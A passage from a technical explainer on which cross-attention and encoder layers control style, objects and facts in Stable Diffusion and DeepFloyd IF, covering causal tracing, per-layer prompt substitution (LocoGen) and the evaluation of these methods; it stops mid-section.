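# Which cross-attention layers control style, objects and facts in Stable Diffusion models and DeepFloyd IF

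## How a prompt reaches the U-Net and how the layers are numbered

Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF are text-to-image models, neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The prompt enters the network through many cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has sixteen of these layers. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) replaced a prompt for a house in the style of Van Gogh with "a painting" in two of them. Much of Van Gogh's style disappeared from the picture, although the other fourteen layers still received his name. Changing the prompt in more layers added little, as the CLIP-Score, an automatic measure of how well an image fits a text, levelled off at two layers.

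To interpret such a result, we need to know what a cross-attention layer does with its prompt and where the two layers sit in the network. The paper numbers its layers in more than one way, so we have to work out their positions.

### From noise to image

All the models in question are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, the developers take an image $x_0$, mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and train the network to predict that noise from the mixture. At step $t$ the mixture is

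$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that at the last step $T$ practically nothing but noise remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the noisy image, the step number and a numerical version $c$ of the caption, and training minimises the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$.

Generation reverses this process. It starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time removing part of the noise that the network predicts. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2024) used 50 such steps to draw sample images from three generations of Stable Diffusion. They used the DDIM sampling rule, as do Basu and colleagues. In its usual setting, DDIM adds no new randomness during sampling, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same image. Two images can therefore be compared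 directly if they start from the same noise and differ only in what two layers received.

Stable Diffusion models add noise to and remove it from a compressed version of the image, called the latent image $z$. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the image by a factor of eight in each direction, so a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. DeepFloyd IF works directly on pixels. Its first stage generates a 64 × 64 image, which later stages enlarge.

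The denoising network in all four models is a U-Net. Its downward path shrinks the image features level by level, halving their side length each time. A middle block processes them at the smallest size, and an upward path then enlarges them back to the input size. Shortcuts carry features from each level of the downward path to the same level of the upward path. The smaller the feature map, the larger the patch of the picture each position represents. Most of these levels have cross-attention layers, on both paths.

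### How a layer takes in the prompt

Before denoising starts, a text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors called the prompt embedding $c$, with one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and SDXL uses one of each. In these encoders, each vector reflects only its own token and the tokens before it. DeepFloyd IF uses T5, a language model in which each vector also reflects the tokens after it.

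A cross-attention layer has two inputs, the image features $h$ that the preceding part of the U-Net has produced and the prompt embedding $c$. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, set out the standard form. Three learned matrices produce queries from the image and keys and values from the text:

$$Q = hW^Q, \qquad K = cW^K, \qquad V = cW^V,$$

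$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V ,$$

with $d$ the length of a query or key vector. Take a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that works at 16 × 16. Its $h$ has 256 rows, one for each position in the image. Its $c$ has 77 rows, because the encoder pads or cuts every prompt to 77 tokens, and each row holds 768 numbers. The product $QK^T$ is then a table of 256 × 77 scores: how well each image position matches each token. The softmax turns every row of that table into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by $V$ gives each position its own weighted average of the 77 value vectors. A position whose query matches the key for "house" takes up mostly the value vector for "house". The layer adds the outcome to the image features and passes them on. (Actual layers run several such computations side by side, in what the field calls heads, and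 join the results.) DeepFloyd IF departs from this form in that its keys and values also contain a part computed from the image.

The prompt acts on a layer only through $K$ and $V$, which each layer computes with its own matrices, $W^K_l$ and $W^V_l$. Every layer receives the same embedding $c$ from outside the U-Net, unaffected by earlier layers, so each layer can be given a separate prompt. The same text encoder turns a second prompt into an array $c'$ of the same shape, and any layer can use $c'$ in place of $c$ without a change to the weights.

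*P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses this freedom to replace the single prompt of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a list of sixteen prompts, one for each cross-attention layer. In its simplest demonstration, the low-resolution layers received "green lizard" and the high-resolution layers received "red cube", and the model generated a red lizard.

Basu and colleagues used the same operation as a test, giving the second prompt, $c'$, to one group of adjacent layers at a time and searching along the network. They write $\{C_l\}_{l=1}^{M}$ for the $M$ cross-attention layers of a model and $C'$ for the few that receive $c'$. Those layers receive $c'$ at every denoising step. With 50 steps, the sixteen cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 receive a prompt 800 times in total, and in the Van Gogh example that prompt is "a painting" 100 times.

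The substitution also affects the rest of the network. A layer that receives $c'$ produces a different output, which changes the image features from which all later layers compute their queries. Those layers still receive the original prompt, but they match it against changed features, and the next denoising step starts from a changed image. The final picture therefore reflects both the direct effect of the two layers and the resulting changes in the rest of the network.

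The exact wording of the second prompt is not certain. It is "a painting" in the captions under the paper's sample images, but "a painting of a house" on Basu and colleagues' conference poster. If the shorter wording is right, the house in the altered picture can only have come from the other fourteen layers, whereas with the longer wording the two layers may also have contributed to it.

### Guidance

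One more step lies between the network's prediction and the image. Models of this kind follow the prompt only loosely if they use the prediction as it stands, and they therefore apply classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021. At each step the U-Net runs twice, once with the prompt and once without it (in Stable Diffusion, with an empty prompt). The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and guidance exaggerates it. Basu and colleagues give the rule as their first equation:

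$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\bigr).$$

This $\alpha$ is a fixed strength and has nothing to do with the $\alpha_t$ of the noise. Readers who know the rule from image-generation software will have met a different version, which starts from the prediction without the prompt:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\bigr).$$

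The two rules are equivalent, since adding and subtracting $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ in the first gives the second, with $s = 1 + \alpha$. The equation in the paper is therefore correct, but the two scales differ by one, so no guidance means $\alpha = 0$ but $s = 1$. Podell and colleagues drew their samples at a guidance scale of 8.0, which is $\alpha = 7$ if they follow the software convention.

Guidance matters for the layer test because only one of the two runs contains a prompt to replace. Basu and colleagues substitute $c'$ in the run with the prompt and leave the other run alone:

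$$\hat\epsilon' = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, c', t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, c', t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\bigr).$$

Subtract the ordinary rule from this one, for the same noisy image, and the run without a prompt cancels:

$$\hat\epsilon' - \hat\epsilon = (1+\alpha)\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, c', t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\bigr).$$

Guidance multiplies any change that two layers make to the network's prediction by $1+\alpha$. At a scale of 8, the change at every step is eight times as large as it would be without guidance. This is partly why a small set of layers can have a visible effect, and the same layers could look stronger or weaker at a different guidance scale.

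### The four networks

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 came out in late 2022, and DeepFloyd IF and SDXL followed in 2023. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer instead of the U-Net. Staniszewski and colleagues explain that each layer in these newer models modifies the text vectors before the next layer receives them.

The table gives the position of every cross-attention layer in the four older networks. The numbering starts at 1 and follows the order the layers run in.

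| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | DeepFloyd IF, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP ViT-L | OpenCLIP ViT-H | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | T5 |
| U-Net parameters | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion | about 4.2 billion |
| Cross-attention layers | 16 | 16 | 70 | 22 |
| Downward path | 1–2 at 64 × 64; 3–4 at 32 × 32; 5–6 at 16 × 16 | as in 1.5 | 1–4 at 64 × 64; 5–24 at 32 × 32 | 1–3 at 32 × 32; 4–6 at 16 × 16; 7–9 at 8 × 8 |
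| Middle block | 7 at 8 × 8 | as in 1.5 | 25–34 at 32 × 32 | 10 at 8 × 8 |
| Upward path | 8–10 at 16 × 16; 11–13 at 32 × 32; 14–16 at 64 × 64 | as in 1.5 | 35–64 at 32 × 32; 65–70 at 64 × 64 | 11–14 at 8 × 8; 15–18 at 16 × 16; 19–22 at 32 × 32 |

The order of the layers comes from the lists in Basu and colleagues' appendix. The sizes for Stable Diffusion 1.x come from Voynov and colleagues, who describe version 1.4; Podell and colleagues treat 1.4 and 1.5 as one architecture. The sizes for versions 1.5 and 2.1 apply to images of 512 × 512 pixels. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also has a 768 × 768 version, in which every level is 1.5 times as wide and as high, but the order of the layers is the same.

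The sizes for DeepFloyd IF follow from its structure. The first stage works on 64 × 64 pixels, the outermost level has no cross-attention, and each level below it halves the side length. The model's total parameter count is calculated from Staniszewski and colleagues' figures for one layer, which has 8.9 million parameters, or 0.21 percent of the model.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have the same basic structure and differ mainly in the text encoder, whose vectors have 768 numbers in 1.5 and 1,024 in 2.1. For SDXL, Podell and colleagues removed the smallest level of the U-Net, took cross-attention out of the largest, and put 60 of the 70 cross-attention layers at the smallest remaining level, 32 × 32. Those 60 layers form six stacks of ten, with two stacks on the downward path, one in the middle block and three on the upward path. The layers in a stack run directly one after another, so three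 adjacent layers in SDXL usually belong to one stack and process image features of the same size. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, even two adjacent layers may process features of different sizes.

In SDXL, the cross-attention layers receive the prompt as a sequence of vectors, but the OpenCLIP encoder also produces one summary vector for the whole prompt, which enters the network by another route. Basu and colleagues alter only the input to the cross-attention layers. When a few of those layers receive a second prompt, the summary vector presumably still comes from the original, so a trace of "Van Gogh" can reach the image without passing through any of the 70 layers.

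### Which layer is "layer 8"

In the paper's results, "layer 8" controls style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a window of two, meaning that two adjacent layers receive the second prompt. Finding that layer in the network requires knowing what was counted as a layer and where the count started.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, their appendix numbers the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31, with two entries for each of the sixteen layers. Entries 8 and 9 are the key and value matrices of the fifth layer to run, which is on the downward path. A reader using this list could therefore mistake "layer 8 with a window of two" for that single layer, when it means two layers in the other half of the network.

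The numbers in the paper's results count layers, not individual key and value matrices. The search for the window starts at layer 8 and widens it step by step, up to a maximum of nine, "for a total of 16 layers". If the numbers counted matrices, 24 entries would be available from entry 8 onwards. The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 also support this, because the layers for facts (which person an office such as "British Monarch" refers to) start at 7. In the matrix list, entry 7 is a value matrix whose key matrix is entry 6, so a window starting there would split the pair, which would make no sense as a swap of prompts.

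The layer numbering seems to start at 1, because there are then the same nine layers from layer 8 to the last of the sixteen. If it started at 0, the last layer would be number 15, leaving only eight. The paper's definitions also number both the layers and the windows from 1. Layers 8 and 9 are then the first two cross-attention layers of the upward path, at 16 × 16, directly after the middle block.

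I would not call the question closed, because two details suggest counting from 0. The appendix numbers the layers of SDXL individually from 0 to 69. The search pseudocode also runs the starting position of an $m$-layer window from 1 to $M-m$, although the text says there are $M-m+1$ windows. The loop therefore misses the last window, but it would cover them all if it started at 0. Copying a loop that counts from 0 into notation that counts from 1 would produce this error. Counting from 1 is still the better reading, but it rests on one figure in an appendix and on inconsistent notation.

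Its importance varies by model. The window sizes below come from the paper's hyper-parameter appendix or its results.

| Reported start and window | Position if the count starts at 1 | Position if the count starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, layer 6, two layers | last layer of the downward path (16 × 16) and the middle block | middle block and first layer of the upward path (16 × 16) |
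| Stable Diffusion 1.5, layer 8, two layers | first and second layer of the upward path, both 16 × 16 | second and third layer of the upward path, both 16 × 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, layer 7, three layers | middle block and first two layers of the upward path | first three layers of the upward path, all 16 × 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, layer 8, three layers | first three layers of the upward path, all 16 × 16 | two layers at 16 × 16 and the first at 32 × 32 |
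| SDXL, layer 15, five layers | downward path, second stack at 32 × 32, layers 1–5 of ten | same stack, layers 2–6 |
| SDXL, layer 45, three layers | upward path, second stack at 32 × 32, layers 1–3 of ten | same stack, layers 2–4 |
| DeepFloyd IF, layer 6, three layers | downward path, last layer at 16 × 16 and first two at 8 × 8 | downward path, all three layers at 8 × 8 |

The choice of count doesn't matter for SDXL, because the window stays inside the same stack of ten either way. It matters little for the Van Gogh result, since both counts put it on the upward path at 16 × 16. It matters more for the windows that start at 6 or 7 in the two smaller models, because they lie around the middle block, where the network turns from shrinking the image to enlarging it. A shift by one can move the start of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 window from the downward path into the middle block, and can take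 the middle block out of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 window.

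## Causal tracing, and why it fails for SDXL and DeepFloyd

Before prompt injection, which gives different layers different prompts, researchers looked for knowledge in image models with causal tracing. Causal tracing starts from a damaged prompt and searches for a single place in the network where a repair brings an attribute back, whereas prompt injection removes an attribute from an intact picture. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* and found one such place in the text encoder and many in the U-Net. In 2024, Basu and colleagues extended the method to newer models. They found no such place in the text encoders of SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, so they developed prompt injection.

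Causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used it to look for facts in language models and located them in the middle MLP layers, which process each token separately. In an image model, the cause is the prompt and the effect is the picture. The intermediate variables are activations, the numbers a layer outputs for a given input.

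### Three runs of one prompt

In the clean run, the model generates an image as usual from a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", and the experimenters store each layer's output at every denoising step.

The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the vectors of "Van" and "Gogh" before the text encoder processes them. This noise is separate from the noise that the model removes from the image. The encoder then produces a corrupted prompt embedding, which goes to all sixteen cross-attention layers, and the style disappears from the image.

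The restored run repeats the corrupted one with a single change. One layer $a_i$ puts out its stored activation from the clean run instead of its own:

$$\epsilon_\theta^{\text{restored}}[a_i] = \epsilon_\theta^{\text{clean}}[a_i].$$

The experimenters make this replacement at every denoising step. If Van Gogh's style returns, they call the layer causal for style.

The U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 70 layers to test in this way. Sixteen are cross-attention layers, and another sixteen are self-attention layers, which pass information between positions in the image instead of from the prompt. There are also sixteen feedforward layers, which process each position separately, and 22 ResNet blocks, which combine neighbouring positions. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers alone, so the matching number is a coincidence. A full trace of one prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes 72 pictures: one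 clean, one corrupted and 70 restored.

Basu and colleagues built the prompts from templates: 168 for objects, 560 for style, 560 for colour and 56 for actions such as a dog running. They also wrote prompts about viewpoint and number, but gave these less weight because the model often gets such prompts wrong even without interference. Prompts about facts, such as the British monarch or the American president, appear only in the paper's editing experiments, not in the tracing set.

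### From a score to a causal layer

The measure of success is the average indirect effect (AIE), the difference that the repair makes to the CLIP-Score, averaged over prompts. For one prompt $p$ it is

$$\text{AIE}(a_i) = \bigl|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}}_{a_i}, p) - \text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, p)\,\bigr| .$$

The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer the experimenters restore, so they drop the second term and compare layers by the score of the restored picture alone. This also avoids a problem with the absolute value in the formula, which would raise a layer's score if restoring it made the picture fit the prompt even less well than the corrupted one. In the talk *Interpretable Generative AI*, Basu gives the difference without the absolute value.

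To set the threshold, the experimenters took ten prompts for each attribute and had people judge whether each restored picture was faithful to its prompt. They averaged the CLIP-Score of each layer that passed on all ten prompts, and used the lowest average as the minimum score for a layer in the full set to count as causal.

This is a small basis for a threshold, and the margins are narrow. An airplane without Van Gogh's brushwork still matches part of the prompt, so losing the style lowers the score only partly. In one of the paper's editing experiments, removing fifty artists' styles from the model lowered the CLIP-Score between pictures and artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. When scores differ by only a few hundredths, a slightly different threshold could considerably change the number of layers counted as causal. A layer below the threshold may also have a real effect that is too weak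 to restore the attribute on its own.

### The U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4

Basu and colleagues found causal layers throughout the U-Net, most densely on the upward path, but which layers were causal depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colour or action, and a feedforward layer on the downward path restored colour. The second ResNet block at 32 × 32 on the downward path restored objects, and according to Basu's talk it was active for all four attributes.

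Restoring individual cross-attention layers worked poorly, which surprised the researchers because the prompt enters the U-Net through these layers. Restoring the one in the middle block recovered actions, but restoring the first did not recover objects, and restoring the last one on the downward path recovered neither style nor action in most cases. When one cross-attention layer is restored, the other fifteen still receive the damaged prompt and can outweigh it, so tracing can miss layers that prompt injection identifies.

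These results cannot show that the first self-attention layer stores knowledge, although the paper describes them as showing where the model stores it. The layer runs before any cross-attention layer has processed the prompt. At the first denoising step, its activation is therefore identical in the clean and corrupted runs, assuming that all runs start from the same image noise, and restoring it changes nothing. The activations differ only from the second step on, when the clean image already contains some of Van Gogh's style. Restoring them therefore copies information about an image that other layers have already begun to form using the intact prompt.

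Another experiment in the paper fits this reading. Basu and colleagues restored the second ResNet block at 32 × 32 and replaced the whole prompt embedding with noise in every later cross-attention layer (thirteen of the sixteen). The right objects still appeared in their example pictures. They concluded that certain activations act as signatures of an attribute and can bypass the prompt entirely. Such an activation evidently carries enough of the clean picture to steer the rest of the network. But restoring it can't show whether the block's weights also hold knowledge about the object.

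### One state in the text encoder

The same three runs work in the text encoder, where the experimenters restore a single token in a single layer. The CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has twelve blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP layer, so each token has 24 activations that can be restored. For objects, style, colour and action, the attribute came back only when the experimenters restored the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject.

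Basu illustrates this with the prompt "Photo of a bottle in a room". Adding noise to the word "bottle" removed the bottle from the picture. He then restored the first self-attention layer at several tokens, one at a time. The bottle returned when he restored the token "bottle", but not when he restored the words at the start of the prompt or "room" at the end. Restoring the ninth self-attention layer did not bring the bottle back at any of the tokens.

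In CLIP's text encoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which may explain why the effect appears at the last token of the subject. Of the two tokens in "Van Gogh", only "Gogh" has a vector that can include information from the whole name, so restoring that vector is probably the best way to undo the corruption completely.

The position in the first layer probably has to do with how the damage spreads. In each block, every token after the subject, including the padding, attends to the subject again. A repair in the first self-attention layer can reach those later tokens through eleven more self-attention layers. A repair in the ninth has only three left, and by then the later tokens have already attended to the damaged subject in most of the layers.

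If so, tracing has found the point where a repair has the widest effect, close to where the damage entered. That makes it a good place to control the text information that reaches the U-Net. Editing experiments support this. Basu and colleagues could remove or replace concepts by changing the first self-attention layer, while the same change in any of the other eleven had no useful effect. But the appearance of a Van Gogh painting is not stored there. After they edited this layer to remove the style associated with Van Gogh's name, the prompt "Starry night painting", which shares no token with the name, still produced that style. They acknowledge that the edit leaves the concept in the U-Net.

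### What changes in the newer models

Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a larger text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H, which has 46 layers by the same count. Basu and colleagues had already examined it in an appendix in 2023. Restoring the first self-attention layer at the last subject token again recovered the attribute, while restoring the fourth or tenth did not. The evidence for a single state is weaker here than for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because they give example images but no scores. Still, the same position worked in an encoder that is almost twice as deep and that other developers had trained separately.

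The 2024 paper adds the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1, as well as both parts of SDXL and DeepFloyd IF.

| Model | Single causal state in the text encoder | U-Net layers traced | Causal layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | yes | 70 | spread throughout, densest on the upward path |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | yes, in example pictures | 70 | densely spread |
| SDXL | no | 227 | about 5 percent |
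| DeepFloyd IF | no | 163 | no strong ones |

Five percent of SDXL's 227 layers is about eleven. Basu and colleagues call this distribution "extremely sparse" in the main text but "slightly sparse" in the appendix. The percentage is more useful than either label, although it depends on the threshold. They report no strong causal states for DeepFloyd IF, but many of its layers could still have weak effects.

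An engineer can remove an artist's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing one layer of the text encoder. In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, causal tracing does not identify such a layer, nor does it identify a small group of U-Net layers to change instead.

### Does a single state require a single CLIP encoder?

Basu and colleagues conclude from the encoder results that a unique causal state arises only when a model uses a CLIP text encoder by itself. All four models are consistent with this, but SDXL is the only evidence that the encoder has to be used alone, and DeepFloyd IF is the only evidence that it has to be CLIP. Both models also differ from the older ones in many other ways, including the size and layout of the U-Net.

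The obvious explanation for the failure in DeepFloyd IF is that its text encoder, T5, uses bidirectional attention. "Van" can take in information from "Gogh" as well as the reverse, so information about the name need not collect at its last token. Corrupting the subject also changes the representations of the words before it, which never happens in CLIP. Restoring one token might therefore leave too much of the prompt corrupted.

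This explanation is more convincing for names than for single words. A subject such as "bottle", if it is one token, has no other part where its meaning could collect. Words after the subject absorb the damage in CLIP too, so the only addition in T5 is the words before it, here "Photo of a". If attention in both directions is the cause, tracing should fail more often for subjects of several tokens than for subjects of one. Separate results for the two groups would test this. (T5 is also a suspect in the failure of later edits to DeepFloyd IF.)

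This explanation cannot apply to SDXL, because both of its text encoders are CLIP models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. That attention pattern seems to make the last subject token special in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. SDXL must lack a single causal state for another reason, and the most direct candidate is its use of two encoders.

SDXL joins the outputs of its two text encoders token by token. Each vector that the cross-attention layers read has 2,048 numbers, 768 from CLIP ViT-L and 1,280 from OpenCLIP ViT-bigG. If experimenters add noise to the subject in both encoders and then restore one activation in ViT-L, more than half of every vector still comes from OpenCLIP, where the subject remains noisy. OpenCLIP's summary vector also comes entirely from this noisy input. The attribute might then fail to return even if each encoder has the same kind of causal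 state as the older models.

It therefore matters whether the repair covered both encoders at once. Basu and colleagues do not specify this where they report the result, but the lengths of their plots are some evidence. The two plots for the encoders of SDXL and DeepFloyd IF end at layers 24 and 46. If self-attention and MLP layers count separately, as in the 2023 paper, ViT-L has 24 layers and ViT-bigG has 64, or 88 together. On that count, neither plot is long enough to cover one encoder and then the other. A plot of 24 layers could represent ViT-L alone, or a simultaneous repair of both encoders that stops where the shorter one ends.

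To help decide between these possibilities, researchers could damage the subject in both encoders, then restore the first self-attention layer at the last subject token in both. If the attribute returns, SDXL has the same causal state as its predecessors, in two copies, and the rule describes a limit of repairing one activation at a time. If not, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in ViT-bigG or in how SDXL's U-Net uses the two sets of vectors. Until this is tested, knowledge could still be as concentrated in each of SDXL's encoders as it was in Stable Diffusion 1.4, despite the finding that SDXL lacks a single causal state.

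### The missing layers in the U-Net

The type of encoder is unlikely to explain the U-Net results. When experimenters trace the U-Net, the encoder only supplies the corrupted prompt, and they restore the image features afterwards. The encoder and U-Net results for DeepFloyd IF therefore need separate explanations.

Depth may be part of the second explanation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a self-attention layer, a cross-attention layer and a feedforward layer form one unit, usually followed by a ResNet block. SDXL has stacks of ten such units, which put thirty layers in a row, each adding a change to the same image features. Restoring one layer in such a stack corrects one of the thirty changes and leaves the rest as the damaged prompt shaped them. Fewer layers can then pass the threshold alone, even if groups of them carry the attribute together.

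Depth does not explain why causal tracing fails for DeepFloyd IF, though. The model has fewer layers than SDXL in this count, yet tracing found no strong causal states in it and about eleven in SDXL. Restoring two, five or ten adjacent layers together would show whether DeepFloyd's U-Net spreads an attribute over groups of layers, which restoring one layer at a time cannot detect.

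## The prompt-injection test and what it can show

Unlike causal tracing, prompt injection tests adjacent layers in groups. (The security attack of the same name is unrelated.) In 2024, Basu and colleagues used it to build LocoGen, a procedure that searches for the smallest run of adjacent cross-attention layers that controls an attribute.

### The search step by step

LocoGen needs pairs of prompts. The original prompt $T_i$ contains the attribute, and the target prompt $T'_i$ leaves it out or replaces it. For style, LocoGen pairs a prompt that names Van Gogh with "a painting". For objects, it pairs a prompt for Snoopy, the cartoon beagle, with one for a "dog". For facts, it pairs "The British Monarch" with "Prince Charles". The models learned mostly from pictures taken before Charles succeeded Elizabeth II in September 2022, so they draw her for "The British Monarch" and associate him with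 the name "Prince Charles".

For a window of $m$ layers, the search runs as follows:

1. The text encoder turns both prompts into embeddings, $c_i$ and $c'_i$.
2. Layers $j$ to $j+m-1$ receive $c'_i$ at every denoising step, while all other cross-attention layers receive $c_i$.
3. The model generates a picture $x_i^{(j)}$ from the same starting noise as the ordinary picture for $T_i$.
4. A CLIP model scores the picture, and the experimenters average the scores over all $N$ prompt pairs.
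5. They repeat this for every possible starting layer $j$ and keep the best one.

The best window depends on the attribute. For style and objects, it is the one whose pictures fit the original prompt least:

$$j^{*} = \arg\min_{j}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}\bigl(x_i^{(j)},\, T_i\bigr).$$

For facts, it is the one whose pictures fit the target prompt most:

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{j}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}\bigl(x_i^{(j)},\, T'_i\bigr).$$

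Basu and colleagues choose the window size $m$ by increasing it until the score passes a threshold. A wider window nearly always changes the picture more, and at $m = M$ every layer receives the target prompt, so the model draws that prompt. The method therefore finds a small group of layers because it stops at the threshold.

The $M-m+1$ possible windows come to 15 for two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68 for three layers in SDXL. If the three layers in SDXL did not have to be adjacent, there would be

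$$\binom{70}{3} = \frac{70 \cdot 69 \cdot 68}{6} = 54{,}740$$

choices. With ten prompt pairs, that is 680 pictures against 547,400. At five seconds a picture, the windows would take just under an hour and the free choices about a month.

Searching only windows of adjacent layers saves work, but it cannot isolate layers that act together at a distance. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoGen tests only 15 of the 120 possible pairs of layers. Suppose layers 5 and 12 both supplied a style, and either was enough to produce it. No window of two layers would remove the style. The smallest window covering both has eight layers, so all eight would seem to matter.

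A greedy search would lift the restriction without requiring more tests. It would test each of SDXL's 70 layers singly, then the best one with each of the remaining 69, then the best pair with each of the remaining 68. That makes 207 tests, the same number as trying every window of one, two and three layers. The search could find separated layers whose effects add up, but it would still miss the pair in the example, since neither layer has a visible effect by itself.

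### What the score rewards

LocoGen counts a low score against the original prompt as success, but the score can fall even when the style remains. For "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it falls if the picture shows a house in another style, but also if the house disappears and the brushwork stays, or if the whole picture dissolves into blotches.

The target prompt "a painting" makes this worse because it omits the house as well as the painter. A window that controls objects could lower the score more than one that controls style, and the search would return the wrong window. The published Van Gogh example still shows a house, so this did not happen there, but if it had, the score alone would not have revealed it.

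The same problem occurs in language-model research. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another. These experiments often measure success by the gap between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer. Any change that damages the model indiscriminately also lowers the wrong answer's score, so the gap moves in the desired direction even though the change had no specific effect. They advise checking the two answers separately. LocoGen's score for style and objects measures only the equivalent of the wrong answer, the attribute that should disappear.

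The score for facts is much harder to raise by accident, because ruining a picture does not make it look more like Prince Charles. The score may still rise for the wrong reason, for instance because the woman in the picture has become some elderly man in uniform, but the picture does have to change to look more like him.

LocoGen gives the chosen layers an embedding that the text encoder made from an ordinary prompt, which counts in its favour. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this kind of replacement to setting activations to zero because it tends to keep a network closer to its training conditions. The combination is still unusual, since no training image came with two prompts for different layers. Three more measurements on the same pictures would resolve most of the doubt: the fit to the target prompt, the fit to the part that should stay ("a house"), and the similarity to the original picture.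 A window of layers that removes Van Gogh's style should lower only the original score and leave the house in place.

The search also always returns a window, because some window must have the lowest average. The gap between that window and the others indicates how concentrated control is. If layers 8 and 9 score 0.20 and most other windows score 0.27, control is concentrated in those two layers. If the others score 0.21, control is spread out, and a slightly different set of prompts could change which window scores lowest.

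### The human check

Basu and colleagues also had people rate the results. Their list has eleven prompts, one of which is a duplicate. For each prompt, they generated three pairs of images with each of four models, leaving out DeepFloyd IF, for a total of 132 pairs. Each pair has one ordinary image and one made with the second prompt in the located layers. Five raters scored each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the attribute had changed, giving 660 ratings.

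The main result is a success rate of 92.58 percent, which counts any rating of 2 or higher out of 5 as confirming the change. If only ratings of 3 or higher count, the rate is 63.6 percent for style, 81.1 percent for objects and 95.8 percent for facts.

If all 660 ratings went into these percentages, the only division of the eleven prompts that fits is six for style, three for objects and two for facts. The counts in the table are based on that division.

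| Attribute | Prompts | Image pairs | Ratings | Ratings of 3 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 6 | 72 | 360 | 229 | 63.6% |
| Objects | 3 | 36 | 180 | 146 | 81.1% |
| Facts | 2 | 24 | 120 | 115 | 95.8% |
| All | 11 | 132 | 660 | 490 | 74.2% |

In the same count, 49 ratings were 1 and 121 were 2. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 therefore lowers the overall rate from about 93 to 74 percent, and more than a third of the style ratings fall below 3.

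The three attributes rank as one would expect from the scoring. Facts, where the search requires a positive match, come out best, and style comes out worst. But style is also a matter of degree, unlike a person's identity. A picture can lose Van Gogh's swirls and keep his yellow, and a rater may reasonably give that a 2.

The result for facts is based on two prompts. Five people judged each pair and three pairs came from each prompt and model, so the 120 ratings are far from independent, and a third prompt could change the figure a lot. The study also lacks a comparison group. Eleven prompts, three images and four models account for all 132 pairs, so no pair used the second prompt in a different window of layers. The ratings support the claim that the located layers change the attribute, most convincingly for facts, but they cannot show that other layers would have changed it less. The evidence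 for that is the CLIP-Score.

### Why tracing and injection disagree

In their 2023 tracing study, Basu and colleagues wrote that the cross-attention layers "are not causally important states". A year later, LocoGen found control over style, objects and facts in a few of these layers. Both results can be right because the experiments test different things.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions for copying activations between runs, and the result of one does not imply the result of the other. In denoising, the experimenter copies an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Causal tracing is a form of denoising. In noising, the experimenter copies an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

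They illustrate this with a circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C. For example, A and B could be two cross-attention layers, and C a later block that turns their combined output into brushwork. The table shows whether Van Gogh's style appears.

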